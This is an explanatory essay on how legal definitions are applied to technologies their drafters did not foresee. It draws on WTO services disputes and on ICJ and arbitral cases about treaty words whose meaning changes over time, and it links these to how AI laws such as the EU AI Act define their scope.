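# How legal definitions are applied to technology their drafters did not foresee: lessons from trade law for AI rules

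## What legal definitions do, and what happens when technology changes

A legal definition fixes which things a rule applies to. Legislators and treaty negotiators choose its words, and judges, officials and companies then apply them for years or decades, often to products the drafters had never seen. Trade law has a long written record of the resulting disputes. Governments now face the same difficulty as they write definitions of artificial intelligence into statutes while the technology changes from month to month.

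One of the trade disputes was about whether a promise made when most people still bought their music on discs also covered downloads. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it promised to let foreign companies take part in "sound recording distribution services". By 2009 digital channels brought in 27 per cent of the recorded-music industry's worldwide revenue, according to industry reports cited in *Renegotiate the WTO Schedules of Commitments* (Peng, 2012). The United States read the promise as covering recorded sound "whether as a physical or non-physical product", as *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) reports. China replied that it had promised access only to the trade in physical recordings.

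### Four ways to fix a rule's scope

Drafters can define by function, by technique, by list or by number.

A definition by function describes what a thing does, so a licensing law for "vehicles that carry passengers for payment" applies to a horse-drawn cab, a taxi and a driverless car. A definition by technique describes how the thing works. A levy on "magnetic recording tape" stops raising money once people record onto memory chips, even if they copy as many songs as before.

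Some legal definitions are lists. A tariff, for example, sets one rate for printers and another for photocopiers, and a customs officer decides which category an imported machine belongs in. This is difficult when the machine fits two categories or none. Other definitions set a numerical threshold, such as the rule that drivers of lorries above 3.5 tonnes need a special licence. Thresholds leave little to argue about when they are applied, but they stay fixed while the things they apply to get heavier, faster or cheaper.

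Real definitions often mix these methods. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), describes a general-purpose AI model mainly by function, as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The same sentence also mentions a technique, self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its training data. The word "including" introduces the technique as an example, so models trained in other ways can also qualify.

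Some AI laws add a number as well, and the quantity they count is training compute. Developers make a modern AI model by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, again and again. Each adjustment takes arithmetic on numbers in floating-point form, which is a computer's version of scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations that went into making the model. (FLOP counts work done, like kilometres travelled. The confusingly similar FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.)

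A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, and the AI Act has one at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the chips could perform at most 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The true total would be lower because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data.

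### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Suppose a town council wants quiet evenings, so in 1990 it bans residents from using petrol-driven garden machines after eight o'clock. At that time, nearly every loud garden machine runs on petrol. Thirty years later, a resident clears leaves at nine in the evening with a battery-powered blower that wakes the children across the street. The ban does not cover the blower because it doesn't run on petrol. It does cover a neighbour's small petrol pump, even though the pump runs inside a soundproof box and nobody can hear it from the pavement.

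The council's rule is under-inclusive because it misses noise that the council meant to stop, and over-inclusive because it catches a machine that disturbs nobody. Both errors arise because the council cared about noise but wrote "petrol". Petrol served as a proxy, a measurable feature that a rule uses in place of the property its authors care about. The proxy worked well in 1990, but it failed when engineers changed the machines so that petrol no longer reliably indicated noise, while the rule stayed the same.

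The council could have written "louder than 55 decibels at the garden fence" instead. That rule would have lasted longer because it refers to the noise itself, but enforcing it takes a sound meter and someone trained to use it, whereas any neighbour can smell petrol. Drafters often use proxies because they are easier to enforce, and doing so is not necessarily a mistake.

Wang and colleagues see the same trade-off in AI law. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants, draft contracts or write children's stories, and each use carries different risks. The features these uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size and how much compute the developer used. Regulators like these features because they are easy to define and measure, but Wang and colleagues argue that they are often poor proxies for the harms that particular applications cause. The argument is convincing for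 a harm like biased hiring, which depends on who uses the model and for what. It is weaker for harms that grow with a model's general ability. For those, whether compute is a good proxy depends on how closely ability follows compute, which is an empirical question.

Their paper also gives a real example of over-inclusion. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, defined AI broadly enough to cover systems that generate "content" as well as those that make predictions or decisions, and it required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can disclose the factors behind a credit score, such as income and past defaults, but a chatbot trained on a vast body of text has no comparable short list. The drafters had widened the definition to include the new technology but kept a duty that made sense only for the old one.

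### What "technology-neutral" means

A technology-neutral rule names an activity, function or effect without specifying the technology. The scope of a technology-specific rule depends on a named technique, device or technical measurement. The petrol ban is technology-specific, and the decibel limit is technology-neutral. A compute threshold names no product, but it is technology-specific because its scope depends on a technical measurement.

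Those definitions concern how a drafter writes the rule, but in policy debate people use "neutral" more loosely. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, calls neutrality a guiding principle of EU technology regulation: legislation should avoid favouring or discriminating against any technology and should look to effects or functions. The term covers at least three separate ideas.

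*Equal treatment of functional equivalents.* If two technologies do the same job, the law should treat them alike. A government that taxes paper books and e-books at the same rate is neutral in this sense.

To avoid favouring one technology, the state sets the goal and lets firms choose the means. Under an emissions trading scheme, for example, regulators cap the total carbon that firms may emit, and each firm decides whether to buy wind turbines or better insulation.

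*Wording meant to last.* The drafter uses general terms so that the legislature will not have to return to the text every few years.

A rule can be technology-neutral in one of these senses but not another. Many legislatures passed statutes specifically about electronic signatures to give them the same force as ink ones, so they achieved equal treatment through technology-specific drafting. A duty to keep records "in a form that nobody can alter afterwards" names no technology and may last for decades, but it favours companies that sell write-once storage. A politician who praises a bill as technology-neutral may mean any of the three.

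Whether a law is technology-neutral also depends on what it is compared with. A statute about AI looks technology-specific next to an ordinary law against unfair hiring, which applies to a biased manager and a biased program alike. But the same statute may be neutral between neural networks and programs that follow hand-written logical rules.

### Schedules and the Vienna rules

A WTO member's schedule of commitments sets out which goods or services it opens to foreign trade, and on what terms. For goods, the member sets a maximum tariff for each product line. For services, which are governed by the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) of 1995, it states for each sector how far foreign suppliers may enter the market and whether they will get the same treatment as domestic ones. China's commitment on sound recordings was an entry under audiovisual services in its services schedule.

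A schedule looks like one country's offer, and pairs of governments often bargain over it without the other members present. Peng notes that some commentators would therefore weigh the ordinary tools of interpretation differently when reading schedules. The WTO's appeal tribunal has refused to. The WTO agreements make schedules an integral part of the treaty text, and the tribunal reasoned that a separate method would make trade commitments less secure and predictable. An interpreter has to look for the common intention of all the members, and what one government privately hoped to gain or keep closed does not settle the matter.

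To find that common intention, interpreters follow the Vienna rules, Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They apply Article 31 first, starting from good faith and the ordinary meaning of the words. In the music case the ordinary meaning is already unclear, because "recording" can mean the captured sound or the disc that carries it.

An interpreter must read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context covers the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes, and certain agreements the parties made when they concluded it. For a schedule entry, the context therefore includes the neighbouring entries and the GATS itself. As for purpose, the GATS preamble refers to expanding trade in services through "progressive liberalization", meaning step by step over successive rounds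 of negotiation. An exporter will stress the goal of expansion, while an importer will stress that it is meant to be gradual.

Under Article 31, interpreters must also consider any later agreement between the parties on the meaning, any later practice that shows such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that bind them. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails over the ordinary one.

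Article 32 lets an interpreter use further evidence, mainly the drafting history and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. The interpreter may always use this evidence to confirm a reading reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Evidence about the state of technology usually comes in under Article 32. In the music dispute, both governments filed a good deal of it, including evidence of when online music shops opened and what Chinese officials had heard about them. Peng found this material confusing, if not misleading, and asked how well a trade negotiator has to understand technology.

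Article 31 refers to the ordinary meaning of a term without specifying whether that is its meaning when the parties concluded the treaty (the contemporaneous meaning) or its meaning when the treaty is applied. The difference may never matter for a word like "vessel" or "grain", but for words about electronics it can decide the case.

The Vienna rules govern treaties between states. Courts that read statutes have their own methods, though wording, context and purpose carry weight there too.

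### Who decides

An agency is usually the first to decide how a legal definition applies to a new technology. A customs office has to classify a new device on the day it arrives, and a regulator has to tell a company whether it needs a licence. Most of these decisions go unchallenged, so much of the law on new technology consists of administrative rulings that few people read. If someone does challenge a decision, a court can overrule the agency, but only on the facts of that dispute and only after months or years.

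Tribunals apply legal definitions in disputes between WTO members. In *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, written for the US Congress, Murrill explains that a panel hears the dispute first, and a party may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each appeal.

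All seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are now empty. Filling a vacancy requires consensus among WTO members, and the United States has withheld its consent for years. According to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020), the terms of two Appellate Body members expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one in office. The tribunal has heard no new appeal since. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again declined. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to, according to the summary in the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and it counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. The same complaint can arise whenever a tribunal applies an old word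 to a new product, because one side can call the result interpretation and the other can call it a new obligation. In the music dispute, the United States itself asked for the broader reading.

WTO panels still hear disputes, and one circulated a report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026. But a government that loses before a panel can file an appeal that nobody is there to hear, and the panel's report then never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

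Because the Appellate Body is out of action, a group of WTO members has agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Thirty-four delegations, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, signed a joint statement on the arrangement in March 2026 (WTO, *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System*, 2026). Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years.

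The remaining option is to change the text. A legislature can amend its statute or delegate part of that power to an agency. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Commission may adjust the compute threshold by delegated act, which amends parts of an EU law without a full new legislative procedure. WTO members can renegotiate a schedule, but they need the agreement of other governments and usually have to offer a concession in return. Throughout the music dispute, China maintained that renegotiation was the only proper way to settle it, and that members wanting access to its online music market should offer something in exchange.

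## Treaty words read as changing over time

Renegotiating a treaty can take years, and a tribunal with a live dispute cannot wait for it. The judges have to choose between what a word meant when the treaty was made and what it means now. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that prepared the 1969 Vienna convention, decided in 1966 that a comprehensive rule on the passage of time "would present difficulties", and omitted the subject. Tribunals have since decided the question case by case.

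### Contemporaneous meaning

The starting point was the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), in which the United States and the Netherlands both claimed a small island south of the Philippines. The American claim came from Spain, which had ceded the Philippines in 1898 and traced its own claim to discovery in the sixteenth century. Max Huber, the Swiss jurist who sat as sole arbitrator, held that a legal fact "must be appreciated in the light of the law contemporary with it". He therefore judged Spain's discovery by sixteenth-century law.

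Huber also held that a right's continued existence depends on the law as it evolves, as the digest entry *Island of Palmas Arbitration Case* (1932) records. By the nineteenth century, a state had to exercise authority over a territory to keep its title. The Netherlands won the island because it had done so.

Lawyers remembered the half about contemporary law and applied it to the wording of treaties. According to the International Law Commission, it led many tribunals and writers to generally favour the meaning a treaty's words had when the treaty was made. There is a good argument for this, because a treaty is a bargain made at a particular time. If two governments agreed in 1890 on a boundary down the middle of a river channel, a later change in how geographers use the word "channel" should not give either of them more land.

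Guillaume (2009), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*, collected the cases on both sides. A judge ad hoc is one whom a state appoints for a single case because none of its nationals sits on the court. In 1952, the International Court of Justice, which decides cases between states, interpreted the word "dispute" in American treaties with Morocco from 1787 and 1836. It gave the word the meaning it had when the treaties were made. Morocco drew no sharp line between civil and criminal matters at that time, so the old meaning was the broader one. Arbitrators took the same approach to "water-parting" on the border between Argentina and Chile, and to place names on the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia.

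### Words that follow the law: Namibia and the Aegean

After the First World War the League of Nations put South West Africa, now Namibia, under South African administration. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the welfare of the peoples in such territories as a "sacred trust". Half a century later, the United Nations had ended South Africa's mandate but South Africa was still there, and the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences followed.

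In its 1971 opinion the Court began, as Huber might have, with what the parties intended when they concluded the Covenant. It then found that ideas such as the "well-being and development" of peoples "were not static, but were by definition evolutionary", and that the parties must have accepted them as such. It concluded that the trust's ultimate objective was self-determination and independence, which few of the governments that signed the Covenant in 1919 had in mind for their colonies. The Court relied on words that already imply change, such as "development", and most treaty words give an interpreter much less help.

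The Aegean Sea case of 1978 depended on the meaning of "territorial status". Greece wanted the Court to decide which parts of the Aegean seabed belonged to Greece and which to Turkey, and it relied on a 1928 treaty for settling disputes peacefully. When Greece joined that treaty, it had excluded disputes about its "territorial status". It argued that the exclusion did not cover the continental shelf, because states had not yet begun to claim continental shelves when Greece wrote the exclusion.

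The Court disagreed. It found that Greece had used "territorial status" as a generic term for whatever international law placed under that heading, so "the presumption necessarily arises" that the meaning was to follow the law as it changed. The 1928 treaty strengthened the presumption because it was designed to be very general and of continuing duration. The International Law Commission adds that the Court checked its reading against United Nations practice and Greece's own conduct in another setting. Greece's exclusion therefore covered the seabed, and the Court had no jurisdiction to hear its case.

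In both cases, the law had changed. "Territorial status" refers to a legal category, so it is fairly natural to read the term as covering whatever that category now includes. A word for a business activity is different, because no legislature or court decides what it includes.

### "Comercio" on the San Juan River

The San Juan River runs from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. An 1858 treaty gives Nicaragua the whole river, even along the roughly 140 kilometres where the south bank is Costa Rican. In exchange, Costa Rica received a perpetual right of free navigation "con objetos de comercio". By the 1990s Costa Rican boatmen were carrying tourists, and the two governments disagreed over whether the treaty protected that activity.

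Nicaragua read the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would limit the right to cargo. It argued that even if the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", people in 1858 understood commerce as trade in goods. It admitted that boats were already carrying passengers on the river very profitably, but denied that anyone then called this commerce. Costa Rica relied on a nineteenth-century Spanish dictionary that also defined "comercio" as dealings between people, and claimed protection even for officials bringing health care and schooling to the villages.

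In *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice interpreted the treaty's wording before considering whether its meaning could change over time. It read "con objetos" as "for the purposes of", because the words that follow, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", make no sense after "articles of trade". The two states had also signed a treaty in December 1857, never ratified, that used a different phrase, "artículos de comercio", for goods. The Court rejected Costa Rica's wide reading of "comercio" because, if nearly every trip counted as commerce, there would have been no reason for the treaty to limit navigation to commerce.

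That left Nicaragua's argument that the word kept its 1858 meaning. The Court agreed that an interpreter looks for the parties' common intention at the time of the treaty, but pointed out that they may have intended a meaning "capable of evolving". It then stated when an interpreter should presume this:

- the parties used "generic terms", necessarily knowing that the meaning of those terms "was likely to evolve over time"; and
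- they entered into the treaty "for a very long period", or it is "of continuing duration".

Where both hold, the interpreter must presume, "as a general rule", that the parties intended the terms to have an evolving meaning.

The Court did not treat the part about the parties' knowledge as a further condition. It gave no evidence of what anyone in 1858 expected to happen to the word "comercio". It found the term generic because it refers to "a class of activity", and found the treaty permanent because it settled a border and called the navigation right perpetual. It then drew its conclusion from those two findings. In practice, an interpreter infers the parties' knowledge from the kind of word they used.

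The present meaning of "comercio" therefore governed. The Court held that a boat sails for the purposes of commerce if it carries goods for sale, or if passengers, or someone on their behalf, pay the operator more than a token price. This test covers tour boats but not police launches or free rides. Villagers on the Costa Rican bank may still take a boat to school or to the doctor, but the Court inferred that right from the treaty as a whole, not from the word "comercio".

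### Judges who took another route

In his separate opinion, Skotnikov (2009) thought the presumption mechanical. He argued that two governments can use a generic word in a perpetual treaty and still mean to fix the right at its original scope, and that neither side had shown otherwise. He found it unlikely that Nicaragua, which was giving up part of its control over its own river, meant to grant a right that would keep growing. He also thought the historical evidence favoured Nicaragua. The main definition of the word in the 1852 Spanish Academy dictionary concerned buying, selling and exchanging things, and an arbitrator in 1897 still described the right in terms of importing and exporting goods.

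Yet Skotnikov reached the same result. Costa Rican operators had run tours on the river for at least a decade. Nicaragua had never protested the tours and had even regulated them, though it repeatedly objected to Costa Rican police boats. In 1994 the two countries' tourism ministers had signed an understanding about tourism on the river. Skotnikov considered this practice enough under the Vienna rules, without any theory about words changing in meaning.

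Guillaume also doubted the presumption, noting that the Court had applied it to "territorial status" but rejected it for "dispute". He would have read a limit on sovereignty narrowly. But he disputed Nicaragua's account of the history. In the mid-nineteenth century, emigrants from the east coast of the United States paid boatmen to carry them across Nicaragua by this river and lake on their way to California. He was inclined to think the drafters already had paying passengers in mind, and he saw no reason to treat tourists differently from other passengers.

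The tourists therefore won on three separate grounds, which makes the case weaker evidence of the presumption's importance than its fame suggests. The Court never decided whether the meaning of commerce had changed, and wrote only "even assuming" that it had.

*Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (Opinio Juris, 2009) reports that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic accused the Court of confusion over interpretation. The judgment does not clearly distinguish between a word changing its meaning and a word keeping its meaning while new things come to fall under it. "Vehicle", for example, meant much the same in 1858 as it does now, although no one had seen a motorcycle. On Guillaume's account, "comercio" already meant activity for gain, and tour boats were a new example of it. On Nicaragua's account, the word had to acquire a new sense, with services added to goods, before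 the boats could qualify. Only a change in meaning strains the original bargain, and new technology often doesn't require one. An interpreter who can show that the old sense already fits the new thing does not need the presumption.

### The Iron Rhine: new technology without a disputed word

The Iron Rhine is a railway from Antwerp to Germany across the Dutch province of Limburg. The 1839 treaty that separated Belgium from the Netherlands let Belgium extend a road or canal over that territory at its own expense, and the two states later agreed on a railway instead. Regular traffic stopped in 1991. Belgium then asked to reopen the line, and wanted to run 43 trains a day, each 700 metres long, at 100 kilometres an hour by 2020.

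The Netherlands replied that so much rebuilding amounted to a new line, which Belgium had to pay for. Belgium said the line already existed and the Netherlands was responsible for its upkeep. In an award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in 2005, the tribunal accepted that nobody in 1839 could have foreseen electrification or modern track and freight stock, and that the parties had expected modest costs.

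The tribunal also saw that the presumption about generic words did not fit, because the difficulty came from "new technical developments relating to the operation and capacity of the railway" and not from a generic term. It still preferred an evolutionary reading, because that would keep the treaty effective. The treaty's purpose on this point was "commercial communication" between Belgium and Germany, with no end date, and a right to run only nineteenth-century trains would have been of little use. The reopened line was therefore not a "new line", but the 1839 article, with its balance of rights and costs, still governed the modernisation. The drafters had written that article for building a route, not upgrading one, so the tribunal read present-day international law into it, including a duty to prevent or reduce environmental harm, to help allocate the costs.

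The award gives tribunals more room than the 2009 test from Costa Rica's case, because it relies on a treaty's purpose where that test relies on its wording. This makes the award's approach attractive for technology but harder to contain. The arbitrators warned that the principle of effectiveness does not allow a tribunal to revise a treaty, but they did not say how to tell when an effective reading becomes a revision. Such a step can be modest. In one of their precedents, a Rotterdam court thought it "reasonable" that an 1884 convention protecting submarine telegraph cables also protected telephone cables, a later invention.

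### "Exhaustible natural resources"

By then the WTO's Appellate Body had already used the idea. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a treaty on trade in goods first concluded in 1947, lets members restrict trade to conserve "exhaustible natural resources". The United States relied on this clause when it banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles from drowning in the nets. India, Pakistan and Thailand replied that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals, not animals, which reproduce.

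In its 1998 report, US–Shrimp, the Appellate Body held that "natural resources" is a generic term which is not "static" but "by definition, evolutionary", borrowing the language of the Namibia opinion. It read the phrase in the light of current environmental concerns, and the turtles qualified. (The United States still lost, because of the way it had applied the ban.)

Governments had come to take the disappearance of turtles more seriously since 1947, but the case involved no new technology. The time gap was also smaller than it looks, because the WTO's founders carried the old clause into the new agreements in 1994 and mentioned sustainable development in the preamble. Someone who insists that treaty words keep the meaning they had when the treaty was made could therefore use 1994 as the relevant date and reach the same result. The International Law Commission notes that the Appellate Body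 has used evolutionary interpretation only occasionally. The main example involving technology is the Appellate Body's reading of China's commitment on sound recordings, an interpretation Peng calls "brave" but necessary.

### Whose intention?

The International Court of Justice maintains that it respects the parties' intention when it updates a word's meaning. This is hard to take literally, because the lawyers who signed the 1858 treaty left no sign that they had considered how the meaning of "comercio" might change. Guillaume quotes an earlier judge, Mohammed Bedjaoui, who argued that law that did not yet exist could not logically have influenced anyone's intentions. Skotnikov went further, calling the Court's finding "extraneous to interpretation" and adding that judges interpret treaties and do not revise them.

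In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on how the parties' later agreements and practice affect a treaty. Conclusion 8 provides that these "may assist in determining" whether the parties' "presumed intention" was to give a term a meaning capable of evolving over time. The Commission did not favor contemporaneous or evolutionary readings, and said that later practice can support either. Its commentary explains that "presumed intention" is the intention an interpreter finds by applying the Vienna rules with the material available at the time of interpretation, not a separate original will.

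One member complained in the International Law Commission's debates that the draft forced an abstract choice between two doctrines. The member proposed asking only whether a term's meaning can evolve, without mentioning anyone's intention. The final text kept the reference to intention.

On the Commission's account, the parties' "intention" is largely a label for the result of interpretation, and the presumption is best understood as a default rule. If the parties use an open-ended word in a lasting treaty and do not fix its meaning, the meaning changes over time. This rule is defensible because drafters who want a fixed meaning can write a definition. That defence is weak for the negotiators of 1858, who had no notice of the rule, but much stronger for those who drafted after the Aegean judgment, including the governments that wrote the WTO agreements in the early 1990s.

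It is also unsettled how far a default can go before it becomes amendment. When states negotiated the Vienna Convention, they voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete an article that would have let the parties' later practice modify a treaty. The International Law Commission says the line between interpreting and amending is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix", and that much depends on the treaty in question. The European Court of Human Rights treats its convention as a "living instrument", and has suggested that state practice amended the clause permitting the death penalty. The WTO's dispute rules forbid rulings that add to or diminish members' rights, and the Appellate Body has refused interpretations that would modify an obligation. An argument that succeeds before human rights judges may therefore fail in a trade case.

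### Applying the test

An interpreter who meets a new thing and an old word can proceed as follows.

1. Read the disputed word in its sentence, and settle any other ambiguity first. If the original sense already covers the new thing, stop there.
2. Decide whether the word names an open class, such as an activity or a legal concept, or a particular object, place or measurement. Only an open class qualifies as generic.
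3. Check how long the parties meant the treaty to last.
4. If the word is generic and the treaty long-lasting, presume an evolving meaning, then look for evidence against it: a definition in the treaty, a closed list, a contrasting phrase nearby, or conduct by the parties that points the other way.
5. Establish the word's present meaning, and ask whether the new thing falls within it without making other words in the treaty pointless.

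The last step can fail even when the others succeed, as it did for Costa Rica's police boats. A 1989 arbitration between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, which Guillaume also describes, shows a related failure. France and Portugal had agreed a maritime boundary in 1960 for what were then their colonies. The arbitrators held that this boundary divided the continental shelf as the law later defined it, because lawyers in 1960 already knew the concept and knew that its outer limit could move. It did not divide the exclusive economic zones, a separate category that no one had yet invented.

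The term "telegraph cables" in the 1884 convention would fail at step 2. The convention was meant to last, but the term names a particular device, so its meaning would not grow to include telephone cables. "Communication cables" would have passed. The Rotterdam court protected the telephone lines anyway because it found it reasonable to read the term as covering them. A tribunal applying only the 2009 test would have had to exclude them.

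## Services commitments and the arrival of the internet

The WTO's founding members wrote their services schedules in the early 1990s, when selling a service abroad usually meant opening an office there or sending documents by post. Within a few years, banks, music shops and betting firms were serving foreign customers online. Most schedule entries name an activity, such as banking, so they are good candidates for an evolving meaning under the International Court of Justice's test for generic terms. But governments had bargained over these entries one by one, and several objected that the internet was opening markets they had never agreed to open.

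### Four modes of supply

The GATS negotiators sorted trade in services by where the supplier and the customer are, and called each arrangement a mode of supply.

- Mode 1 is cross-border supply: an accountant in Mumbai emails a tax return to a client in London.
- Mode 2 is consumption abroad: a patient flies to Thailand for dental work.
- Mode 3 is commercial presence: a Spanish bank opens a branch in Chile.
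- Mode 4 is the presence of natural persons: an engineer travels to inspect a bridge.

For each sector it lists, a member states its limitations on market access (quotas, monopolies and similar caps) and on national treatment (treating foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones) for each mode of supply. "None" means that the member keeps no limitations, which is the fullest commitment it can make, while "Unbound" means that it makes no commitment.

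New technology can move a service from one mode to another. Anuradha (2018), in *Technological Neutrality*, gives the example of construction. A government that wrote "None" for cross-border (mode 1) construction in 1994 was probably thinking of an architect posting drawings, because nobody could put up a building from another country. It wrote its real conditions under mode 3, where it expected foreign builders to arrive. If a foreign firm can now send a design file to a 3D printer on the building site, it may argue that it is supplying construction under mode 1, so the mode 3 conditions don't apply. That argument might fail, because someone still has to own and run the printer. Anuradha warns that Kenya, which made a full mode 1 commitment in transport, may have similar trouble regulating ride-hailing companies such as Uber.

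The negotiators had foreseen part of this. Their 1993 scheduling guidelines discuss cross-border hairdressing, which was not technically possible, and advise members to enter "Unbound" with an asterisk in such cases. If the service later became possible, the entry would still mean "unbound". Anuradha takes this as a rejection of technological neutrality. The advice supports the opposite conclusion about equally well, since members had a way to protect themselves against future technology and those who wrote "None" did not use it. Anuradha's better point is that a government can only use the asterisk for a method of supply that it has considered and judged impossible.

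### The discussions of 1998–99

In GATS debates, "technological neutrality" means that a commitment on a service applies whatever technology the supplier uses. Serious discussion of the idea began after May 1998, when trade ministers called for a work programme on electronic commerce. That November, WTO staff wrote *The Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (WTO, 1998) for the Council for Trade in Services, the committee of all members that oversees the GATS. The staff went through the treaty article by article but said they were not interpreting it authoritatively.

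The United States took the firmest position, telling other members in February 1999 that there "should be no question" that existing commitments include electronic delivery. Egypt had already objected in December 1998 that electronic supply had developed further than many GATS negotiators expected. It added that the internet favoured mode 1 at the expense of modes 3 and 4, although members had chosen their commitments based on how competitive they judged each mode to be at the time. India said in June 1999 that nobody could presume this principle applied automatically to every commitment.

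The Council adopted its progress report a month later, as the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (1999). It recorded three points as the "general view":

- Electronic delivery falls within the GATS, which applies to all services however suppliers deliver them.
- The GATS is technologically neutral "in the sense that" it has no provisions distinguishing between technological means of supply.
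- The means of delivery does not alter a specific commitment, so a commitment permits electronic supply unless the schedule states otherwise. A member that wants to exclude a technology can do so in the column where it describes the sector.

The report also lists many questions that the delegations could not settle. They had particular difficulty telling mode 1 from mode 2 online, because a customer who uses a foreign website could be seen as receiving the service at home or as visiting the supplier abroad. They disagreed on whether everything that arrives electronically is a service, and some suggested that a download might be neither a good nor a service. They also disagreed on whether a commitment on telecommunications includes internet access. Some delegations thought even the basic points were complex and needed further examination.

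An earlier draft of the July report went further. *Technological Neutrality* (Smith, 2017), a presentation for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries in Geneva, quotes a version prepared for a meeting in February 1999. In that version, members "generally agreed that the principle of technological neutrality applied" to GATS commitments. The July report instead recorded a "general view" and described neutrality as the absence of treaty provisions that distinguish between technologies. This is weaker evidence, because the absence of a rule against new technology does not by itself show that a government has promised to accept it. The July report's third point, on commitments, therefore matters most in a dispute.

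### Does the principle bind anyone?

Opposition continued for years after the 1999 report. India said in October 2000 that it had reviewed the reports and found no collective agreement. In 2001 it argued that members have to make fresh commitments for new services that rely on new technologies. Cuba pointed out that the GATS contains no definition of technological neutrality, and that the idea came from the negotiations on basic telecommunications. A 1997 chairman's note from those negotiations stated that suppliers may use "any means of technology" unless a schedule provides otherwise. Uruguay, Malaysia and the Philippines rejected the principle as a general assumption in 2003. Panama proposed making electronic commerce a fifth mode of supply, which would have avoided the argument about modes 1 and 2.

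Anuradha, who collected these statements, sees a rough divide between developed and developing countries. Hong Kong, which supported the principle, and Hungary, which regarded electronic commerce as ordinary trade by electronic means, were exceptions. The broad reading does not always hurt poorer countries. Third World Network, usually critical of the WTO, noted that mode 1 had become important to developing countries because many had built facilities to supply outsourced work over the internet. An Indian call centre or software house, for example, depends on other governments' mode 1 commitments.

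The United States has not always treated technology as irrelevant. In 2001 it proposed separating "express delivery" from courier services because express companies use advanced electronic systems and handle items from end to end. Brazil replied that it did not see how advanced technology could justify the distinction.

Only the WTO's Ministerial Conference and its General Council can adopt binding interpretations of the WTO agreements, by a three-fourths majority, and they have adopted none on this point. The "general view" also does not easily count as a later agreement between the parties under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, because India and others disputed it before and after the Council recorded it. The July 1999 report is best treated as evidence of what many governments understood. It should count for more against a country that wrote its schedule after that date, because that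 country could have read the report and added an exclusion.

### Internet gambling and the American schedule

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state that licensed online betting companies, brought the first WTO dispute about the internet. Most of the companies' customers were in the United States, where federal law made taking such bets a crime. Antigua complained that the United States had opened its market to gambling but banned foreign suppliers from serving it.

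The American schedule did not mention gambling, but it had an entry for "other recreational services (except sporting)", with "None", meaning no limitations, for market access under mode 1. The United States argued that "sporting" includes betting, so the exception excluded gambling from the commitment. The Appellate Body accepted that, in the abstract, the word can have this meaning as well as the narrower one Antigua proposed.

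The panel found in 2004 that the entry includes gambling, and in 2005 the Appellate Body reached the same result by different reasoning. Most members had built their schedules from W/120, a common list of service sectors that refers to numbered classes in a United Nations product classification. That classification lists gambling as a recreational service separate from sport. The panel had treated W/120 and the 1993 guidelines as context under Article 31. The Appellate Body treated them as supplementary evidence under Article 32, because nothing showed that the members had adopted them as an agreement about the treaty's meaning. It then concluded that the United States had followed the list, so the entry's exclusion of "sporting" services did not cover gambling.

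The panel also found that the United States had made a commitment on gambling, even though it had long banned much gambling at home. It is hard to believe any American official meant to open this market, but a government that copies a shared list commits itself to what the list contains. The campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale warned that the same method would bring UN codes into other American entries, including one on retail sales of medicines. At the time, the US government was trying to stop people buying medicines from abroad.

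The panel then held, in paragraph 6.285 of its report, that a market access commitment implies a right to supply the service "through all means of delivery, whether by mail, telephone, Internet etc.", unless the schedule specifies otherwise. A member that wants to exclude one of those means "should do so explicitly in its schedule". On this reading, a government that has written "None" for mode 1 cannot defend a ban on online supply by pointing out that it still allows supply by post.

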